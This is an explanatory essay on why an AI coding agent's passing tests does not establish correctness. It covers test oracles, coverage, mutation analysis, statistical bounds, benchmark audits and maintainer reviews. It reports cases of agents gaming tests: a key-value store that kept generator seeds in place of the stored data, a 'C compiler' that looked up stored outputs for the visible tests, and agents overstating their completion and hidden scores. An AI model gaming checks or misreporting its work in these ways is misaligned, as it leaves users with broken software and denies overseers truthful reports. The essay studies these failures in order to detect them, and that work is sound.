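# When an AI agent's work passes every test and is still wrong

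## What it means for a program to pass its tests

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a task, writes code, runs it, reads the results and repeats, without a person directing each step. Earlier AI tools for programmers completed a line or suggested a repair, and the programmer judged each suggestion, but agents work alone for much longer. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), Liu, Krentsel and colleagues used a group of cooperating agents to build working databases from scratch, each in under twelve hours and at a median cost of $63. Building a database of that class has historically taken a doctoral thesis or a sustained team effort inside a company. Sion and April point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) that nobody can review code line by line at the rate agents now produce it. The usual sign that the work is finished is therefore a short message that every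 test has passed. How far that message can be trusted depends on what a test is and on several other conditions that must all hold at once.

### The agent's loop

A program's specification is the written statement of what it must do. A key-value store, for example, is a simple database that stores each piece of data (the value) under a name (the key) and returns it on request. Its specification might require that reading a key returns the value last written under it, or nothing if someone has since deleted the key.

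A test is an input together with a way of judging whether the program's output for it is right. For example, a test might write "blue" under the key "colour", then read "colour" and expect "blue". The source of the judgment is called the oracle. Here the oracle is a stored answer, "blue", but it can also be a rule (reading a key must return the last value written to it), another program or a person. Visible tests are those the agent can run while it works, such as a file of twenty tests in the project folder. Hidden tests check the same specification, but the agent cannot see them while it works. For example, a customer might have a test that deletes "colour", writes it again and reads it, and keep that test on a separate machine until delivery.

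The agent reads the specification, writes a first version and runs the visible tests. Suppose nineteen of the twenty pass, and one fails because a read after a delete returned "blue" when it should have returned nothing. The agent reads the failure message, finds that the delete cleared the disk but left a copy in memory, changes the code and runs all twenty again. When they all pass, it stops and declares the work done. In many projects the agent has also written some of the tests.

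In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write the stopping rule of this loop as E(P, R, M) = pass. The loop stops when an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts the program P, given the written requirements R and a description M of the conditions in which the program is assumed to run. Only P changes during a run of the loop, so further rounds bring the program closer to what the evaluator accepts but do not correct the evaluator.

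### Wants, specification, setting and program

Whether work is correct depends on what it is compared with. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished the possible comparisons in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, whose definitions the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page sets out for students. A requirement describes the world as the customer wants the machine to make it. A domain assumption describes the world as it is regardless of the machine. A specification sits between them and also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Zave says the outside world is "the only thing" in requirements, rather than just the most important one. For example, a shop's requirement is that customers find their baskets as they left them, rather than that the shop has a database.

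| | What it is | In a shop that keeps baskets in a key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| Want (R) | What people wish to be true in the world | A customer who comes back tomorrow finds the same basket |
| Specification (S) | The written statement of what the program must do | A read returns the value last written under that key |
| Setting (W) | What people assume about the program's surroundings | The disk keeps its contents when the power fails |
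| Program (P) | What the code does when it runs | Whatever it does, faults included |

Sion and April use this division to define a correct development, which requires both S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S. The first statement means that the specification (S) and the assumptions about the setting (W) together guarantee what people want (R). The second means that the program (P) satisfies the specification. Tests provide evidence about the second statement but almost none about the first. A program can meet its specification and the baskets can still vanish because the disk did not behave as everyone assumed.

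Krentsel and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions, but they use R for the written requirements rather than for what people want. They call a mismatch between what people want and what they wrote down a "requirement gap", and a mismatch between the assumed setting and the real one a "model gap".

### Five premises

Getting from "all tests pass" to "the work is correct" takes five premises:

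1. The expected answers are right.
2. The tests examine the behaviour that matters.
3. The agent did not fit the program to the tests.
4. The tests really ran, and the message about the results is truthful.
5. The specification and the assumed setting match reality.

If any one of the five fails, passing the tests no longer establishes that the program is correct. The program may still be correct, or its fault may lie in a situation that never arises in use. Distinguishing the five is useful because their failures need different repairs. For example, adding more tests does not correct a wrong expected answer.

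A test with a wrong expected answer may accept a wrong output and let a fault through. It may also reject a correct output, and an agent that keeps editing until every test passes may then break a correct program. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has AI models repair real faults reported in open-source projects. Krentsel and colleagues note that the people who screened it for a cleaner edition removed tasks whose tests rejected valid fixes.

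The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument about whether tests examine enough in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample. The circuit will perform a negligible share of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows beforehand which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

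A few months later, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), Dijkstra added that random sampling will miss whole classes of critical cases and that "only the most obvious blunders will show up".

The "never" is too strong for very small programs. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has 65,536 possible inputs, and a tester could try them all in a few seconds at the speed of Dijkstra's multiplier. Dijkstra's argument also applies only to someone who treats the mechanism as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. Dijkstra recommended reasoning about the program's internal structure, so that a handful of cases could stand for all the others.

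The problem gets worse as programs get larger. Dijkstra wrote that if each part of a program is correct with probability p, a program of N parts is correct with a probability of something like p^N. If each part has a 99 percent chance of being correct, a program of 100 parts has a 37 percent chance of being entirely correct, and a program of 1,000 parts has about 4 chances in 100,000. The formula is rough because it treats faults in different parts as independent, but it explains why testing that is adequate for one function is weak evidence that a whole system is correct. Even small repairs can be wrongly counted as correct. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of the screened edition of SWE-bench in which 7.8 percent of the patches that counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

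Sampling matters more because the agent writes its program with regard to the sample. The loop ends when the tests pass, so passing them works as the agent's goal. Sion and April note that far more programs pass the visible tests than satisfy the specification, and nothing in the loop favours those that satisfy it. At the extreme, a program could simply contain a list of the twenty expected answers. Every failure message also gives the agent more information about what the tests accept. The usual way to detect a program fitted to the visible tests is to run hidden tests and compare the two sets of results.

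Relying on a test result assumes that the tests really ran. In a study comparing a builder's tests with those of a separate checker, Sion and April found that many of the tests had not run properly. Their harness, the software that runs the tests, called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the one known to be right. The harness recorded each crash as a failure. This defect affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had first counted as invalid. They discovered it because a builder agent refused to change its code and replied that the test functions had received no arguments. Recording a crash as a failure is safer than recording a crashed or skipped test as a pass, because a failure gives somebody a reason to investigate.

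In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes whether a check ran reliably on the intended version of the program from whether the check is a good test of correctness. Even an excellent test suite provides no evidence about the current code if it ran on an earlier version. An agent's declaration that it has finished doesn't establish that its work is correct either. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs by four AI models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs, and an external check found that it had solved the task in 44 percent of them.

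That leaves the specification and the setting. Specifications omit things, often because they seem too obvious to write down. Liu and colleagues asked for a database with an 8 GB memory budget. The first workable version used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation, because nobody had specified that it should leave some room to operate. Specifications can also be ambiguous. Krentsel and colleagues imagine an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic, which the networking team and the billing team read differently. The setting can differ between testing and use. A test may replace an outside service with a stand-in that has no limit on requests, or a driver update may shrink the memory available to a program that ran well the day before.

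Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Much of what people want is tacit, and they recognise a violation only when they see one. A fuller description of the setting cannot provide that certainty either, because it is also a model, and reasoning inside a model cannot establish that it includes everything important. The argument rules out only certainty, so there is still plenty of room to make both gaps smaller. It also does not apply to narrow cases such as the 8-bit adder, where the wanted behaviour and the possible inputs can both be described in a sentence.

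### The database that stopped storing data

An AI agent made a key-value store roughly six times faster. The new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing the data. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells this case from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Stoica is a co-author of both Berkeley papers, and Liu and colleagues give the first-hand account.

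In one experiment, AI agents were improving a key-value store round by round against YCSB, a standard benchmark for these databases. After about twelve rounds without progress, the store's speed increased about sixfold. YCSB computes each value it writes from the key and a small seed, a number that starts off a generator. Instead of storing the full value, the agent's program kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The correctness checks passed because the program returned the same bytes that YCSB had written.

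Storing seeds was faster because they fit in memory. Liu and colleagues give an example specification with 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. At that size the values take up 25 GB, so a store that keeps the actual values has to read from disk repeatedly. The seeds take up 4 GB.

Two of the premises held. The expected answers were right, since each one was what the benchmark had written. The tests also ran and produced the reported results, including the speed on that workload. But the tests wrote only values that the generator could reproduce, so they did not check whether the program could store data, which is what a database is for. The program contained the benchmark's own generator, so it fitted the tests about as closely as a program can. The assumed setting was also false, because customers' data does not come from a generator.

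Krentsel and colleagues argue that the specification was also at fault, because nobody had written that the store must preserve arbitrary values. They admit that they had not thought to do so. Yet the printed example does require a read to return the last value written. If that sentence covers every possible value, it already rules out the seed trick, and the fault lies with the tests instead. The disagreement has little practical effect, since Krentsel and colleagues recommend fixing the requirement and the benchmark together.

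Adding more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The fixed suite in the published version of the system compares a read with an earlier write up to 1.07 billion times in a single run, and a program can recompute a billion predictable values as easily as a thousand. Hidden tests would also have passed if their values had come from the same generator. Liu and colleagues propose putting fresh randomness that the program cannot reconstruct into the values on every run, and adding checks such as restarting the store and reading the data back.

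None of the tests in place at the time exposed the trick. A gain of 20 percent might not have surprised anyone, but this one was large enough to surprise a human reviewer, who opened the code and found a pseudo-random generator in the part that handles read requests.

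## How much of a program's behaviour the tests examine

Programmers often judge how thorough a set of tests is by its coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, while branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, so an `if` statement has two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false one. Both are easy to measure because a tool only has to record which parts of the code ran.

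Suppose the shop's specification says that delivery costs £5 and is free for orders of £50 or more. An agent writes this function in Python:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

One test checks that the fee on an £80 order is 0. It runs all four lines of the function body, so line coverage is 100 percent, but it takes only one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50 percent. A second test checks that the fee on a £20 order is £5. It takes the other branch, so both measures are now 100 percent. Both tests pass, but the function still wrongly charges £5 on an order of exactly £50, because the agent wrote `>` where the specification requires `>=`.

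A line also counts as covered even if no test checks the result. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, that a test can run a changed statement without checking the behaviour it affects. Two tests that called `delivery_fee` with 80 and 20 and ignored the answers would also reach 100 percent coverage. Coverage can't reveal missing code either. If the specification also required a surcharge for islands and the agent left it out, coverage could still be 100 percent, because it only counts lines that exist.

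### Planting faults on purpose

A good set of tests detects real faults, but usually nobody knows which faults a program has, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) observe in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*. Mutation analysis therefore plants known ones. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants detected.

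Here are five mutants of the delivery function, with the fee each one returns:

| Change | £80 order (test expects 0) | £20 order (test expects 5) | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee = 5` becomes `fee = 6` | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| `fee = 0` becomes `fee = 1` | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| `>` becomes `<` | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| `50` becomes `60` | 0 | 5 | No |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 0 | 5 | No |

The mutation score is 60 percent, although coverage is complete. Both undetected mutants change what happens near £50, so the programmer can see where a test is missing. The programmer looks up the specification and adds a test that expects a £50 order to be free, and the original function fails it. The last "fault" in the table was actually the correction. The tool cannot detect this, so the programmer learns it only from the specification.

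The score depends on which faults the tool plants. After the repair, the three tests would detect all five kinds of change but still miss a change from 50 to 40. Some mutants are impossible to detect. If every total is a whole number of pounds, `total > 49` behaves exactly like `total >= 50`. Somebody has to recognise such harmless changes and leave them out of the count.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

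Mutation analysis reruns the tests for every planted fault, so it would be convenient if we could use coverage instead. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether we can in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, because earlier studies disagreed and some had ignored the number of tests. A bigger suite runs more lines and catches more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage itself contributed nothing.

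Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate to high correlation between a test suite's coverage and its effectiveness at detecting planted faults when they ignored the number of tests in the suite. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a summary for programmers from It Will Never Work in Theory, attributes most of the predictive value to the number of tests.

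Whether the number of tests should be held fixed is debatable. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage*, a 2015 reply by a mutation researcher, treats the strong relation between raw coverage and mutation score as the main result of the 2014 paper. A team deciding whether to write more tests has no reason to hold the number constant, and looking for lines that never ran is a sensible way to choose the next test. Holmes, with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), later proposed a way to estimate how likely tests that meet a given goal, such as running every line, are to detect a particular fault. Low coverage is still a useful warning, since tests cannot catch a fault in code that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good.

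This matters for agents because their tests often reach high coverage easily. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) examined tests written by large language models (LLMs) and found that line coverage clustered near 100 percent while mutation scores varied. The correlation between the two was 0.11, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. When coverage is nearly the same for every suite, it cannot distinguish good suites from bad ones. Suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31. This need not contradict the 2014 result, because the newer figure compares suites for different pieces of code, and complicated code may have more tests and still be harder to test well.

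*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) used real bugs instead of planted faults, which are only a substitute for them. Across all the suites combined, every coverage measure correlated below 0.5 with the share of bugs detected. The correlation was moderate to strong when the study compared each model's average results. Coverage may therefore be better at showing which model writes stronger tests than at showing whether a particular suite is adequate.

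To find missing code, it makes more sense to measure how much of the instructions the tests cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) estimates how much of the written prompt a set of tests exercises. Among sets of the same size, those that covered more of the prompt detected more faults. In sets of three tests, going from covering none of the prompt to covering all of it raised the chance of detecting a fault by 7 to 9 percentage points. The gain disappeared in larger sets because they already had a high chance of detecting the fault.

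### What a clean run shows statistically

None of these measures gives the failure rate that customers will experience. A run of passed tests can put an upper limit on that rate if the tests are a random sample of real use.

Let p be the probability that the program fails on a randomly chosen request. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without a failure is unlikely. Setting

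(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20. Taking logarithms, n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

After 100 passed tests the bound is about 3 percent, and after 10,000 it is about 0.03 percent. If the shop handles a million requests a day, those bounds correspond to about 30,000 and 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million passed tests, and no number of tests brings it to zero. The 95 percent means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would pass every test in such a run less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular program is good enough.

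The calculation assumes that the tests have the same mix of requests as real use, that each test is drawn independently, and that the oracle recognises every failure. It also assumes that nobody changed the program in response to those tests, and that customers keep using it in the same way.

An agent's visible tests break several of these assumptions. Somebody usually picked the tests by hand, and the agent edited the program until it passed them, so even a bad program can pass them all. A large n can also mislead, as it does for the database that stored seeds instead of data. A billion passed comparisons would put the bound at about three failures in a billion, but only for values from the benchmark's generator.

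Random tests are also inefficient at finding some faults. Suppose one order in 200 comes to exactly £50. The delivery function then has a failure rate of 0.5 percent, and 100 random orders would miss the fault about 61 percent of the time (0.995^100). A tester who reads the specification and tries the boundary finds it with one test. That test doesn't estimate the failure rate, though, so a careful team needs both kinds of test.

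### Strengthening the tests of a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, the screened edition of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks. For each task, an agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it, including those the developers wrote for their own fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents.

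The AI model GPT-5 strengthened the tests in two stages. In the first, it read the problem report, the developers' fix and their tests, and wrote additional tests. It then generalised any tests that were too closely tied to the developers' fix. Next, a tool identified which lines in the same function or class affected the changed lines or depended on them, and the model wrote further tests for any of those lines that had not run.

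The second stage was a form of mutation analysis. Instead of swapping symbols, the model wrote plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix that passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version was relevant to the problem and whether it behaved differently from the fix. The model wrote a new test to catch any wrong version that passed the strengthened tests, and loosened any test that rejected a version judged equivalent to the fix.

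The final tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78 percent. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, had rejected only 105 of these patches, so the number of faulty patches found depends heavily on how thorough the audit is.

Yu and colleagues also measured what each stage contributed. Most of the improvement came from the model's first batch of extra tests, which exposed at least one bad patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this only to 198, and using the planted wrong fixes raised it to 251.

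One task asked for a change in how Django, a framework for building websites, hands a database password to another program. The Python function that starts the other program accepts the password only as text, so the developers' fix converts it to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, but they failed when a new test used a password that was not text, such as a whole number. The problem report quoted in the paper does not mention such passwords. The need to convert them follows from how the Python function works and from the developers' fix, so a programmer could reasonably have missed it. A user with a numeric password would still hit the fault.

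Most of the faults were more substantial. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

Some of the added tests were too strict. Their expected answers come from the developers' fix, but a different fix can also be valid. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required details peculiar to the developers' version. They corrected those tests before arriving at the figure of 2,184. When they left out the 53 tasks instead, 1,683 rejections remained, or 15 percent of all the patches. The finding therefore holds, though it still relies on the same researchers' judgment about the other 447 tasks.

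### Auditing each solution separately

Tests written in advance can catch only the mistakes that their writer anticipates. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, therefore had an AI agent inspect each successful attempt and write tests for its weaknesses. The agent first split the prompt into requirements and noted which ones the existing tests covered. It then looked for code in the attempt that no test had run and for requirements that the attempt might violate. Whenever it suspected a fault, it wrote a test that had to fail on the attempt and pass on the benchmark's reference solution. A second agent, using only the prompt, then checked whether the task required the behaviour being tested. An attempt counted as refuted only if the second agent approved at least one test.

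One task was to implement a way to assign values to selected positions in a list, including in reverse order. One attempt copied the values one at a time, which worked when they came from a separate list. But when a program assigns the list 1, 2, 3 to itself in reverse, the first copy overwrites the 3 before the code has read it, so the result is 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. The official tests used only separate lists.

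Of 4,487 attempts that had passed, the audit refuted 1,545, or 34.4 percent. The rate varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80 percent of the refutations. DeepSWE uses long, original tasks and handwritten tests meant to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from old projects. Its high rate of refutations suggests that even carefully written tests do not easily cover larger tasks, which have more requirements to violate.

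The least certain step in the audit is interpreting the prompt. Each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, so there is little doubt that the attempt and the reference solution behave differently. But an AI model had to judge whether the prompt required the reference behaviour. Yao and colleagues also tried a method that took less work, reusing each test on every other attempt at the same task. The full audit agreed with only about half of the resulting refutations, and the team attributes the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts.

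Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on three of the benchmarks. It rejected 248 attempts, about half of which the full audit had refuted. They note that tests based on a reference solution can penalise choices the prompt leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* makes a similar point about developers' tests, which can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change.

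On SWE-bench Verified, both audits found faulty patches that the benchmark had counted as solved, at rates of 7.6 and 19.78 percent. The lower rate comes from a newer model, GPT-5.6, and a stricter rule about what counts as a fault, and neither paper separates their effects. Wu and colleagues decline to pool such rates because the patches and the rules for judging them differ between studies.

Faulty programs written by people also pass incomplete tests. AtCoder, a programming contest site, accepts a program if it passes a hidden set of tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents each problem's statement and one correct solution, and had them write new tests. They ran these tests on 20,375 accepted programs written by people. They counted a failure only if the input was legal under the problem statement and the expected output agreed with a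 majority of independently written solutions. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9 percent, and five agents' tests together exposed 906. The official tests were still slightly better at catching programs already known to be wrong, so the new tests worked best as an addition to them.

### Speed, security and maintainability

All the audits so far check whether a program gives the right output. A program can do that and still be unsafe, too slow or hard to change later, and ordinary tests rarely check for these problems.

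A test that compares outputs can pass however slow the program is, unless somebody sets a time limit. Separate speed benchmarks help, but they measure only the workloads they contain. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent for a month to build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The engine became 1.4 times as fast as a widely used one written in Rust on the benchmark the agent was working with. When Luu tried it on a different collection of searches, it was ten times slower in some cases.

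Security is difficult to test because attackers look for the inputs that fail. The 3/n bound assumes that requests arrive at random, but an attacker who finds one harmful request can send it a thousand times. A shop's search box may return the right products for every ordinary phrase and still let someone type a command that reads other customers' addresses. The security company Trail of Bits argues that generated code needs particular care with security. Its *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) contrasts compilers, which must preserve the meaning of a programmer's code when they translate it into machine instructions, with language models, which provide no such guarantee when they turn a request into code. Yu and colleagues also warn that patches which pass weak tests may omit checks on input, although they did not measure how often this creates a security hole.

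A study by the AI evaluation organisation METR in August 2025 gives better evidence on whether the people who maintain a project would accept an agent's work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and on average 38 percent of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to use without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those still had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed.

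METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a larger study that used the projects' own maintainers as reviewers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official version.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

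Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for faults in behaviour that the tests had missed, where the patch did not solve the reported problem or broke something else.

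The study does not show that agents cannot produce acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, without the chance human contributors normally get to respond to comments. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact proportion probably does not hold for current agents.

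Some newer benchmarks try to include the maintainers' judgment in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one that Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built with more than 20 open-source maintainers. Each task took about 40 hours to prepare. The benchmark checks whether the code works and also grades it against a list of criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, some of the criteria are "blockers", and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero.

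## Code fitted to the tests the agent can see

Passing a set of tests is evidence that a program is correct because a faulty program would probably fail at least one of them. For example, a program that gives the wrong answer to 10 percent of requests has only a 12 percent chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests (0.9^20). A correct program is certain to pass all 20, so it is about eight times as likely to pass as the faulty one.

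But an agent rarely stops after one attempt. Suppose it writes 30 versions, each wrong on its own random 10 percent of requests, and keeps any version that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 98 percent (1 − 0.88^30). An agent that writes only faulty programs is then almost as likely to pass every test as one that writes a correct program, so passing is weak evidence that the program is correct. Because the agent selected the program for passing these tests, the tests are no longer a random sample of what the program will have to handle.

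Real agents do better than random guessing. They read the failure messages, so they need fewer attempts, and many of their edits fix real faults. The last version is usually better than the first, even though the fact that it passes every test is weaker evidence that it is correct.

In the extreme case, a program only looks up the expected answers to 20 visible tests. The 3/n bound would put its failure rate below about 15 percent, but the true rate is close to 100 percent.

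Fitting is usually less obvious than that. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares five runs in which agents tried to lower an error score on data from Quran recitation. Two of the runs reached almost the same error on the visible data, 0.044 and 0.045, but their errors on the hidden data were 0.080 and 0.588. Most of the 0.588 error came from one component of the score. Both agents knew that a hidden set existed and that memorising the visible data would not help.

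Hidden tests avoid the problem because the agent did not use them to choose its program. They lose this advantage if somebody reports the results to the agent and it edits the program again.

### Features that work separately but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured fitting on 30 programming tasks by the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

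Each visible test checks one feature from the specification. The hidden tests mostly combine those features, as real users would, and the specification warns the agent to expect this. The reference solution for each task passes both sets, so the tests are possible to satisfy. The gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes.

One task was to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately that it can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might combine these features in one query, joining employees to their departments, grouping them by department and keeping only some of the groups. One program passed 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones. It handled each feature in its own piece of code, and the grouping code could not find columns that the join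 had added. This task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about nine percentage points.

Across roughly 2,000 runs, every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores could not distinguish good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with the size of the reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, in the fitted trend, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

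The most extreme program was supposed to be a C compiler. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table and wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the matching output. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

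### Three causes of a gap

Reward hacking usually means raising a measured score without achieving the goal behind it. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to the whole gap, but a gap can have at least three causes. The last two columns of this table list what we would expect from each cause.

| Cause | What the agent did | New tests of single features | If the agent could also see combined tests |
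|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaming | Wrote code to satisfy the tests, knowing that it did not do the job | Mostly fail | It may game those as well |
| Features built in isolation | Made each feature work but did not connect them | Mostly pass | The hidden score rises |
| Plain failure | Tried to build the whole program and could not | Some fail | Many of the combined tests keep failing |

Ordinary bugs can produce a large gap between visible and hidden test scores because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works in 95 percent of the situations a test might set up. Visible tests that each check one feature then pass 95 percent of the time. If failures are independent, hidden tests that need four features at once pass only 81 percent of the time (0.95^4), a gap of about 14 points. If the agent then fixes the failures it can see, the visible score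 rises to 100 percent. If those fixes are narrow, the hidden score hardly changes and the gap grows to almost 19 points, although the agent has done only ordinary debugging.

In SpecBench, models with lower scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues concluded that less capable models tend to hack more. But weaker models would also do worse on harder tests without gaming anything, so this result doesn't show whether the larger gaps come from gaming or inability.

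In their next, more informative experiment, they also let the agents see some combined tests and kept the hidden tests the same. On the SQL task the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, as we would expect if the agent could connect the features but had no reason to. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to combinations that are hard to implement. The hidden score alone would be a clearer measure here, because the gap can also shrink when the visible score falls.

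Reading the code provides more direct evidence. A table of stored answers is hard to explain as an honest attempt at a compiler, while four SQL features that each work but share no data look like poor design. Zhao and colleagues classified the programs by reading their code and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common, and the researchers write of the isolated SQL features that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking". Their findings therefore support a narrower claim than their name for the gap implies.

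SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different collection of tests. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had fitted it to those visible tests. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the earlier collection had not covered. About half of the hidden tests came from that earlier collection, so the compiler's score on them isn't comparable with the other agents' scores.

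### When the hidden cases are equally hard

A gap between visible and hidden scores is easier to interpret if both sets of cases come from the same source, because the hidden ones are then no harder on average. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The average gap was 18 points across the 21 tasks that could be scored on both visible and hidden cases, but 10.6 points on the nine where both came from the same source. On five of those nine it was at most 3.1 points, so hours of work against visible cases do not always lead to serious fitting.

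The software tasks had worse results. About one attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. Deliberate gaming explains little of this. AI reviewers read all 2,912 attempts in the study, and people checked what the reviewers flagged. Only 38 attempts, or 1.3 percent, included an effort to raise the score without doing the engineering.

Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, at 35 points. It also tried exploits most often, but in only 5.3 percent of its attempts. In one task, agents had to write programs that rebuild machine parts from drawings. Argon's best attempt rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly, then scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on hidden parts of the same kinds. It had missed details that the examples did not include.

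The visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. They were much less useful for predicting the chosen attempt's hidden score. The agents overestimated their own hidden scores by 21 points on average. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour and told them to check every change against the visible cases. The agents became more cautious about changing their work, but their hidden scores did not improve.

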